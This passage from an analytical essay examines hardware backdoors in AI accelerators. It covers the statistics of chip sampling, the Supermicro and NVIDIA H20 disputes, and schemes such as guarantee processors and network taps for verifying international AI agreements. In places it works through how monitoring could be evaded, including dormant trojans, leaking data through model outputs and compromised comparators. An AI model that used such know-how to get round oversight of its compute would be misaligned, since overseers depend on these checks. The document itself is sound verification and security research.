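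Another proposal is to test the laboratories. The organisers would mix some deliberately altered chips into the sample and commit to a sealed list of them beforehand. A laboratory that skipped its work would pass altered chips. The results would also give an estimate of s. If a laboratory found all 20 planted chips, the inspector could be 95% confident that the laboratory catches at least 86% of similar alterations.

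But the manufacturer would have to make the planted chips, which gives it an excuse to produce altered ones. The workshop notes also leave two outcomes unresolved. If a laboratory passes a planted chip, the laboratory may have been careless, or the manufacturer may have listed a chip it never altered. If a laboratory reports that an unlisted chip was altered, the organisers face the original dispute again.

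### What a clean sample is worth

If an inspector finds no altered chips in a random sample, they can put an upper limit on the share of altered chips in the batch. Drug-safety researchers use the rule of three for this. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of n patients in a trial had a side effect, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. For chips, 100 clean results give a limit of about 3%, or 3,000 altered chips in a batch of 100,000. A thousand clean results lower the limit to about 300 chips. If the laboratory recognises only half of all alterations, and its misses are independent, both limits double. The sample can't limit the number of chips with alterations that the laboratory is unable to detect.

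A clean sample may do little to change the inspector's opinion. Suppose the inspector initially sees a 10% chance that the batch contains 100 altered chips and a 90% chance that it contains none. After 100 clean results, the chance that it contains altered chips is still 9.1%. After 2,950, it is about 0.6%. Meletis and colleagues, writing about cattle, say that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test, and that neither is possible. Testing every chip destructively would leave the buyer with none.

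Sampling can also deter an attacker who would otherwise have tried. Let p be the chance of getting caught, R the value of a successful attack and C the cost of being caught. If discovery ruins the attack, it is worth attempting only when

(1 − p)R > pC

Suppose the inspector destroys 100 of 100,000 chips. If the attacker needs 1,000 altered chips, the chance of detection, p, is 63%, and a penalty of about 0.6 times the reward is enough to make the attacker lose on average. The penalty has to be 9.5 times the reward if the attacker needs 100 altered chips, and 999 times if the attacker needs only one.

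A commercial foundry could lose most of its customers over one proven trojan, and that loss might deter a modest theft even at the larger multiples. Flashbots acknowledges this argument but does not accept reputation as a sufficient guarantee. The penalty also depends on whether others believe the laboratory and can tell who made the change. Identifying who made it is harder when several companies had access to the layout. A government that wanted access to a rival's most valuable AI model might accept the risk, particularly if it could plausibly deny the finding.

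## Disputed cases of suspected chip backdoors

The best-known recent accusations of hidden hardware concern Supermicro's server boards (2018) and NVIDIA's H20 accelerator (2025). In neither case has the accuser produced a tampered part for others to examine. The accusations differ in what an inspection could settle. Supermicro's boards supposedly carried an extra component, which a technician could find without opening any chips. China's questions about the H20 concerned tracking and remote shutdown, which could depend on a hidden circuit or on ordinary software controlled by someone else.

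| Suspicion | What an inspector needs | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An extra component on a board | The board, its parts list, a magnifier and perhaps an industrial X-ray machine | Boards that nobody checked, and changes inside the legitimate chips |
| A misused management feature | Documentation, the source code of the chip's built-in software, and recordings of its network traffic | Functions that stay silent during the test or arrive in a later update |
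| A hidden change inside a die | Several chips to destroy, the layout file, electron microscopes, and weeks or months | Changes that images do not show, and backdoors in the layout itself |

### The Supermicro boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* reported that Chinese spies had reached almost 30 American companies, including Amazon and Apple, through the technology supply chain. The security journalist Krebs (2018) summarised the alleged method as secretly adding a chip the size of a grain of rice to server circuit boards. The boards came from Supermicro, a Californian company that is one of the world's largest suppliers. As AIwire (2018) recounts the story, Amazon detected the hack in 2015 while considering buying Elemental, a video-compression firm that used Supermicro servers, and an outside company in Ontario helped examine Elemental's security. According to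 Tech Monitor, Bloomberg said 17 sources had confirmed the story.

Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the central claims of Bloomberg's report the day it was published. Supermicro's share price fell 40% after the report (Sverdlik, 2018, *AWS, Apple, Supermicro Attack Bloomberg’s Spy Chip Report*). Apple then told two congressional committees that it had never found malicious chips in any server and that the FBI had never contacted it about such an investigation, according to The Verge (2018). Ars Technica pointed out that Apple's denial was far more detailed than one would expect from a company under a government gag order. Apple also suggested that Bloomberg's reporters might have misunderstood a 2016 incident in which a Supermicro server in Apple's design lab had infected firmware (the software built into a device).

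Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, listed the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre among those who denied the Bloomberg report. Schneier, a security expert, found the story plausible but did not believe it. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared.

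His argument is stronger for a board than for a die. Any of the companies could have compared a suspect board with Supermicro's drawings, photographed the extra part and sent it to a laboratory. An unexplained component would not prove espionage, since manufacturers revise their boards and substitute parts. But the laboratory would have needed to take apart only one small chip, whose location was already known.

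In December 2018, a third-party audit of old and new Supermicro boards found no evidence of malicious chips, according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). This is good evidence against a change made to every board, but weaker evidence against one aimed at selected customers. If one board in 1,000 carried the extra chip, a random check of 100 boards would miss it about 90% of the time. The best evidence would have been the servers that Amazon supposedly had someone examine in 2015, but nobody has produced them.

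Bloomberg stood by its report and repeated the central claims in 2021, and Supermicro again denied them. The account of added chips is probably wrong, given how many people would have had access to the evidence, but the public cannot question the anonymous sources or inspect the allegedly altered boards.

### China's questions about the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20, a restricted relative of the H100, for sale in China under US export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip and submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The regulator also cited unnamed American experts, who had said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking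 chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

The regulator's statement cited no test of an H20. The allegation rested on what NVIDIA might be able to do, but a company can know how to build a tracking function without having put one in a particular product. State media went further. Reuters reported that the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian said hardware backdoors could enable remote shutdown, and that the newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs".

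NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* expands on this denial, distinguishing optional software that the user controls from a shutdown switch wired into the chip. The post recommends independent validation as part of good product security but offers no outside inspection of the H20.

The distinction between software and wiring is sound, but later events showed that software can locate a chip without a secret circuit. In December 2025 NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The company confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). An inspector who found no secret circuit would therefore still need to check what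 data the installed software sends and who receives it.

In November 2026 Bill Foster, a member of Congress, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could meet the tracking requirements of a proposed law, the Chip Security Act. He recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. If he is right, the regulator had reason to think tracking was feasible, but his account is not evidence that the H20s sold in China had a hidden tracker, still less that anyone could switch the chips off.

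### What it would take to clear the H20

Chinese companies already owned H20s, so China was better placed than most buyers to inspect the chip. Price would not have been a serious obstacle either. In October 2026 a Chinese university paid about $123,000 for two H200s, more capable chips of the same generation, according to Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. At that price, 16 chips, enough to strip each one down to a different layer, would cost about $1 million.

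Imaging different layers on different copies of the chip would work well here. The suspect is the designer, so a backdoor would probably appear on every copy. If the H20's die is about as large as the H100's, one 91-beam microscope could image all 16 layers in about a month, plus the time to prepare the chips.

The regulator would then have a very large set of images and no layout file to compare them with. It could ask NVIDIA for the file, but a match would show only that the foundry had not altered the design. Someone would still have to work out what the circuits do.

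Even finding a circuit that can switch off the processor would be little proof of a backdoor, because chips need ways to cut power or slow down when they overheat, and a remote command could use the same controls. To establish who can give that command, the inspector would have to examine the firmware and how updates are delivered. A clean review would cover only the current firmware, which later updates could change.

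Recording the chip's network traffic would be cheaper and would catch an H20 that regularly reported its location. It would miss a function that waits for a rare message or for a timer inside the chip to run out. An operator can block outside commands by isolating the computers, but this wouldn't stop a timer. A 56-bit counter that advances a billion times per second, for example, takes more than two years to run out, provided the power stays on.

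NVIDIA could therefore have helped by giving a laboratory acceptable to both sides the layout, the firmware source code and the means to check that purchased chips match them. This would have revealed some of its most valuable secrets to the laboratory, which still could not have guaranteed that it had found everything. Neither NVIDIA nor the regulator appears to have published the results of such an examination.

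### The dispute after the summons

Chinese authorities restricted purchases of NVIDIA chips without publicly resolving the question of backdoors. In August 2025 they discouraged companies from using H20s, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said he hoped the company's answers to Beijing would be "sufficient" (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that in September the regulator told companies to stop testing and ordering another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

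Security may not have been the only motive for the restrictions. According to Notebookcheck, people familiar with the matter told reporters that senior Chinese officials had taken offence at remarks about the H20 by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. China also had an industrial reason to favour its own chipmakers. These motives make the restrictions poor evidence that the regulator had found something, though they don't show that its concern was insincere.

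Later purchases are just as hard to interpret. A review of procurement records in The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that some institutions with military ties explicitly requested NVIDIA chips in their tenders. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H20's generation in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The buyers may have believed NVIDIA's denial, isolated the chips, or accepted the risk. NVIDIA has since stopped these shipments without giving a reason.

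In an August 2026 filing, NVIDIA still said it would answer any further questions from China. It also said that H200s sold to China under US licences must be inspected in the United States before shipment. A suspicious Chinese buyer could see this inspection as another point at which someone could have tampered with the chips.

Legislation could soon change what the dispute is about. In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The draft that Infobae describes would require a way to locate exported chips, such as site inspections, company declarations or a signal from the chip, but would not allow anyone to disable the chips. If exported chips came to carry a documented location function, a Chinese inspector would have to show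 that the function did nothing else, rather than discover whether one existed. That could be difficult because the function's legitimate messages could conceal others.

### Has anyone confirmed a factory-made trojan?

No one appears to have publicly confirmed that a commercial chip was maliciously altered inside a factory. The confirmed examples in the research literature are demonstrations, in which researchers usually alter a design file or a reprogrammable chip because they cannot alter a finished one.

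Backdoors that originate with the designer are better documented. In 1993 the US government openly promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted messages but gave the authorities a way to obtain the keys. Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported in 2012 that they had found an undocumented way into the ProASIC3, a reprogrammable chip with military customers. They found it through electrical tests and attributed it to the designer, but the manufacturer denied that it was a backdoor. Neither case involved a foundry departing from the layout it received.

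The absence of confirmed cases offers little reassurance, because few published studies cover advanced chips and governments that can examine them more thoroughly have reasons to stay silent. An intelligence agency that finds a foreign backdoor may prefer to monitor it or use it to pass false information to whoever planted it. A company that finds one in its own product could expect disclosure to lower its share price, as the allegations did to Supermicro's.

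A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose a laboratory fully examines one altered product in ten, recognises the change half the time, and publishes one discovery in five. The chance that any given altered product becomes a confirmed case is then

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01

If each altered product had a 1% chance of being publicly confirmed, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no confirmed cases with ten altered products, and about a 5% chance with 300. The 1% figure is a guess, but if it is right, the lack of confirmed cases is strong evidence against there being hundreds of altered products and very weak evidence against there being a handful.

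A better reason to think such changes are rare is Schneier's argument that attackers have easier, more effective and less obvious ways to put backdoors in networking equipment. For example, bad firmware alone was enough to infect Apple's server, which came from the same supplier as the supposedly altered boards. An attacker can write malicious software in days, aim it at one victim and delete it afterwards. Changing a chip requires access to the design or the factory, and the altered chips take months to reach customers. They cannot be withdrawn if the attacker's plans change, and each one remains as evidence against whoever altered it.

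Secrecy is another difficulty, because an operation inside a factory may need several people to keep quiet for years. If Bloomberg's account is true, 17 people talked to reporters within about three years of the discovery.

These arguments apply best to ordinary commercial chips, whose users are usually vulnerable to software attacks anyway. They are weaker for a buyer with isolated networks and carefully checked software, because hardware may then be the easiest way in. By bunnie Huang's estimate, adding a block to an older network chip would also cost little relative to a national intelligence budget, though altering a leading-edge chip would cost far more. So factory-made trojans are probably very rare across the whole market, but that average is a poor guide to the risk for a government buying accelerators from a rival.

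Laboratories could make the public record more informative by publishing clean results, including which layers they imaged and how many planted changes they caught. If the chance of confirming each altered product rose from 1% to 30%, the chance of confirming at least one in ten would be about 97%.

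## Proposals for AI agreements that depend on trusted chips

Suppose the United States and China agreed to test their most powerful AI models before deploying them. Each would want evidence that the other was not secretly training or running something else. Each country would be both a prover, whose claims need checking, and a verifier, which checks the other's claims. AI chips are a natural source of evidence because they do the computing. A chip could in principle record its work and sign the record with a secret key.

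Both sides would then have to trust the same chip. If an American data centre reported its work through NVIDIA's accelerators, Chinese verifiers could suspect that NVIDIA had given the chips a way to sign false records. If a Chinese data centre used the same accelerators, its owner could suspect that they leaked secrets or would shut down on command. China's regulator had similar suspicions about the H20.

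### Four steps to a trusted chip

In a July 2025 working paper for the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They conclude that states could eventually verify an AI agreement in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features inside the AI chips, two on monitoring devices outside them, and three on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work).

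Features inside the chip would give the most detailed evidence. The main one is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate naming the code and data behind each model. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current chips are robust enough. One interviewee said security researchers had broken every hardware security module (the part of a chip reserved for security tasks) they had got hold of. Another said it was very hard to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. A verifier who distrusts the supplier also has to worry about deliberate flaws.

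The paper sets out four steps for securing the hardware:

| Step | What it involves | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | The designer publishes the design, or the verifier uses a designer and foundry it trusts | Trade secrets |
| Authenticate | Laboratories take apart and image a random sample, or overseers watch production | Slow, costly and never done for a whole leading-edge chip in public |
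| Test | Reviewers look for flaws with mathematical proofs, test cases and simulated attacks | Proofs are hard to apply to complex designs |
| Mitigate | The parties cancel compromised keys, stop using the chip or rely on other evidence | Nobody can repair a circuit after manufacture |

A chip designer could try to protect its secrets by letting a secure computer examine the design and report only the result. But the verifier would need some other reason to trust that computer, since its chips are also hard to verify.

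Authentication requires two comparisons. The laboratory checks its images against the layout file, and then someone has to show that the layout matches the hardware description that reviewers read. A verifier who trusted the designer could skip the second comparison, but a rival state can't. One way to make that comparison is to rerun the software that turns the description into a layout. Baker and colleagues note that a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once, and that the software can give different results from the same input. A mismatch would therefore not prove that anyone had cheated.

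The other option is to recover the netlist from the images and prove it equivalent to the description. In *Integrity at Every Link*, Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers call for automatic, error-free and non-destructive reverse engineering, followed by proofs that link the finished device to its original specification. They say that no established formal process yet secures hardware across the whole supply chain, despite research programmes at the US defence research agency DARPA and the German research ministry.

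### Watching production at the factory

Overseers would rely less on opening a chip afterwards if they had watched it being made. Aarne and Petrie suggest monitoring production of the guarantee processor, a small security chip that would accompany each AI accelerator. Factory machines would be unable to make any other design unless a representative of an international body authorised it. Each major bloc would keep someone on site, and cameras would cover the facilities. An organisation other than the manufacturer would test every chip, with each production line's chips sent to randomly chosen test sites. Intelligence agencies would be rewarded for defeating the system in authorised attempts.

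Aarne and Petrie argue that an attacker would have to compromise several machines unnoticed, add backdoors to particular batches, and rig the random assignment so that those batches reached a corrupt test site. The altered chips would then have to get past the final sampling and imaging. But a dormant trojan would probably pass the electrical tests at an honest site too, so the attacker would not need to rig the assignment. The protection therefore depends mainly on overseeing the machines and imaging a small sample. Aarne and Petrie's more modest claim, that even imperfect oversight would make other attacks easier than tampering during production, is more convincing.

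Overseers would still need a way to check what the machines were doing. They could compare the masks with the approved layout, which is easier than inspecting a chip because a mask's pattern is on its surface and usually four times larger. They would then have to make sure that the factory used only those masks. Masks do not determine the dose of impurities, which depends on machine settings, so checking only the masks could miss a doping change. The parties would also have to trust the design.

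Factory employees offer some further protection. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's mask normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so many employees would know. Dorschel and colleagues, by contrast, assume that one insider could swap cells without coworkers noticing. Both could be right if the insider acts before the factory makes the first masks. When a government orders the change, the paper trail helps only if someone is willing to reveal it.

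Inspectors would at least have few factories to watch. According to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the 5 nm process used for most AI chips. Nvidia's Rubin has moved to 3 nm, but TSMC is still the obvious place to start. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to keep production concentrated, partly so that inspectors have fewer sites to monitor.

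*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring fabrication plants to find out how many AI chips exist and where they go, with cameras or other checks to track them afterwards. An inspector can count chips and seal boxes without knowing what the circuits do. Such monitoring would help expose a secret data centre, but it would not show that a chip's signed records were true.

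### Limiting inspection to a small component

The parties could inspect only the guarantee processor instead of the whole accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a companion report, describes how the processor might work. It would observe the accelerator, check its work against agreed rules and sign a statement that the rules had been met. It would sit inside an enclosure that revealed tampering or disabled the accelerator in response. Because the processor would be small and would not need to compete on speed, its makers could publish the design without giving away the accelerator's secrets. Laboratories could then compare scans of randomly chosen processors with that design.

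The amount of imaging this avoids depends on how much the processor has to do. Petrie and Aarne would ideally have it double-check one of the 192 processor blocks on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerator. A processor with a 192nd of Rubin's transistors would have about 1.75 billion, or 58 million cells at 30 transistors each. At the density of the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues examined, those cells would cover about 38 mm². One ordinary microscope would need about two months to image the transistor layer at that experiment's speed, compared with 3.4 years for an 800 mm² die. At the experiment's error rate, the software would also raise about 14,000 false alarms. This is a lot of work for one chip, but a well-funded laboratory could do it. A processor that only signed messages and enforced simple limits could be much smaller.

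A clean guarantee processor is useful only if it gets accurate information about what the accelerator does, and an untrusted accelerator could send it false measurements. In the design that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the accelerator's internal workings. One way to build this would be to modify the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to others. Third parties might be able to do that without redesigning the accelerator.

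Putting the processor on the accelerator's own die would make it harder to bypass. But the processor would then be made with the same leading-edge process and at the same foundry as the accelerator, and a laboratory would have to destroy a whole accelerator to examine it. A separate chip avoids these problems, but an attacker can disconnect it more easily, which makes the enclosure more important. Aarne and Petrie consider physical defences harder to verify than circuits, because engineers can't prove mathematically that an enclosure is secure.

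The processor's secret key is another weak point. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) says that users of secure processors currently have to trust that the design is sound, that the chip was made faithfully, that nobody copied the key during production, and that nobody can extract it later. Imaging the circuit cannot confirm the last two, and anyone with a copy of the key could sign false records with a different machine. Bellemare suggests deriving the key from process variation, which the manufacturer cannot predict or control, but says this needs more research.

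### Paired processors from rival blocs

Two blocs that cannot verify each other's processors could each supply their own. Aarne and Petrie describe a device in which two processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc, receive the same data. If their outputs differ, the device locks. A backdoor in one processor would not be enough to get a forbidden workload approved, because the other processor's output would differ. Each bloc would need to trust only the processor it made, and other countries could trust the device if they believed that the blocs would not collude.

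Both sides still have to trust the comparator that checks the processors' outputs against each other. A comparator is much simpler than a processor, so inspecting it is more realistic. Aarne and Petrie would protect it with an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps one box inside another, with each bloc supplying a box. The two blocs also have to agree on a specification, and pairing doesn't protect against a flaw in that specification because both processors would reproduce it.

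Pairing also makes sabotage easier. A hidden trigger in one processor could make its output differ from the other's on command, which would lock every device that contained it. With only two processors, the owner could not tell which was at fault. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three and following the majority, so the device could keep running if one gave a wrong output. But then two compromised processors could outvote the third, so the parties would need a third supplier that neither suspected of siding with the other. Matching outputs would not stop a processor from leaking secrets in other ways, such as through radio emissions.

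As a rough illustration, Aarne and Petrie suppose that redundancy would raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost, which seems tolerable. Pairing the accelerators themselves would be far more expensive, because every calculation would run twice and the rival bloc would have to make an accelerator fast enough to keep up.

### Monitoring devices outside the AI chip

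Baker and colleagues' two off-chip approaches treat the accelerator as untrusted and gather evidence from outside it. Network taps copy some of the data that travels between chips or servers. Analogue sensors record signals such as power use so that the verifier can estimate how much computing took place. Specialists can optimise these devices for security and add them to existing hardware. But inferring a chip's activity from outside is imprecise, and Baker and colleagues think this approach best suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Monitoring all traffic between individual accelerators would require changes to advanced networking hardware, some of it in the same package as the chips.

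The newer design of Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, places the taps at the edge of the data centre. It works in several stages:

1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet that could hide a message and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry one either.
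2. A processor trusted by the verifier computes hashes of the contents and sends the verifier only those hashes.
3. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover a copy of the hashes. The prover recomputes them to make sure that nothing else is leaving.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks that it produces the same result.

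Overwriting the packets requires random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The result is unpredictable if at least one side chose its number at random.

Monitoring the accelerators' links through splitters removes the need to inspect the accelerators or to find a processor that both sides trust. However many trojans an accelerator contained, the prover would still have trouble getting the results of secret work out through the monitored links. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these contain no logic. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes the simplest type as two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

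But the scheme relies on the monitored links being the only way out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring to others and acknowledge that radio signals, power lines and even heat could carry information. A prover could also hide data in the answers its AI models give to customers. A rerun can round numbers slightly differently unless it uses the same hardware and software and processes the same number of requests together, so a verifier who can't count on those conditions has to allow small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token, a token being a short piece of text. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 megabits per second:

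200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000 bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would get out in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable could largely close this gap, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent systems that do so with little loss of speed. The gateway also only prevents results from leaving, so detecting secret work whose results stay inside would take further monitoring.

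The secure facility needs fast chips to rerun AI workloads, which seems to bring back the problem of trusting an accelerator. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted computer give an untrusted accelerator the inputs but not the answer the prover claimed, so that a malicious accelerator can't simply repeat it. The accelerator could still recognise a marked input and return an answer arranged with the prover in advance, so the proposal also compares the results of at least three computers from different suppliers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party.

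Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to building AI accelerators or general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust. That seems right, given how far inspection falls short on leading-edge chips. Inspection would still be needed, because each side needs confidence in its own chips, and even a simple tap needs a complex signal processor to turn light into bits. Cankaya says securing the supply chain for such a processor takes years, even if only one country has to trust it.

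*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of accelerators. For example, a group of 128 could have fast internal links but an external link that is too slow for distributed training, though still able to carry text to and from users. The verifier would have to check the cables and the limiter but would not need access to the accelerators' code.

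### Simpler and older chips for the trusted part

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design, so a machine called an information barrier measures its radiation and gives only a yes or no. The inspector fears that the machine will always give a yes, and the host fears that it will leak the measurements. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted machine.

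Kütt and Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors. One Rubin compute die has about 40 million times as many. The 6502 was made with 8-micrometre technology, so its features are large enough to see with an ordinary optical microscope. Kütt and Glaser add that its designers had little reason to plant a backdoor for this use because they could not have foreseen it. A modern copy sold as an old chip could still contain one, so inspectors would still want to open some chips.

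A 6502 processor is far too slow to hash a data centre's network traffic. Running at 1 MHz, it completes at most 500,000 instructions per second. Even if it needed only one instruction per byte, it would be 25,000 times too slow for a single 100-gigabit link, which is typical at the edge of a data centre. Computing a hash takes many instructions per byte, so the real gap is much larger. The processor could still compare a few thousand finished hashes or control the release of a yes-or-no answer.

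Chips from nodes such as 28 nm fall between these extremes, and Huang hopes to check them by combining infrared images with self-tests. FPGAs also fall in between, and Petrie and Aarne think they may be easier to check because their structure is more uniform. Users can also rearrange an FPGA's circuit, which is the protection that Huang's messaging device relies on. Cankaya and colleagues expect FPGAs to be fast enough for network taps. FPGAs run AI models much more slowly than accelerators do, so they can replace the trusted part but not the chip that it monitors.

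### Secrets, cost and chips already in use

Designers may object to disclosing even part of an accelerator's design. Baker and colleagues reply that customers might value the extra assurance, and that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading designs. The reported thefts are unlikely to persuade a company whose current design is still secret. One advantage of a guarantee processor or an external tap is that it is a small separate component, so its design would be easier to publish.

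Buyers may also avoid chips with built-in controls. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that these controls could push customers towards suppliers in countries such as France, Germany or Israel, and cites the H20 dispute as an early example of the backlash. Publishing a chip's design might ease fears of hidden functions, but not opposition to the controls themselves.

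Replacing insecure accelerators would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s, about one year's shipments of data-centre chips at 2023 levels, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Additions to existing machines have to cost far less. Cankaya aims for under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1%. Petrie and Aarne consider 1% to 2% acceptable in ordinary circumstances and perhaps 20% with strong political support.

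New features would also take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all leading accelerator designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started now, the change would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. External devices could arrive sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version of a retrofitted guarantee processor would take less than two years to design and test.

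Much of this equipment is still at an early stage. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned Aarne and Petrie's reports, and by 2025 a prototype could monitor an accelerator through its power use. Cankaya describes early work by Amodo Design, an engineering company, on network taps and proving that a computer's memory is empty. Cankaya and colleagues had not built their gateway when they published the design in 2026. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* said that chip monitoring still had to move beyond prototypes and be able to withstand attacks by states.

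Companies have already installed millions of accelerators that no rival state watched being made, and it is too late for factory oversight to cover them. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by recalling some chips to add guarantee processors. They expect the census to find most chips, since a few large companies own them, but doubt that it could rule out secret government data centres. External monitoring is the most practical option for the rest, because it doesn't depend on how the accelerators were made.

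The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a stricter fallback. Owners would have to switch off AI hardware if the treaty's technical body decided that current methods could not show it was free of prohibited uses. Inspectors or other approved checks would continually confirm that it stayed off. This avoids having to trust the chips, but the owners lose the use of them.
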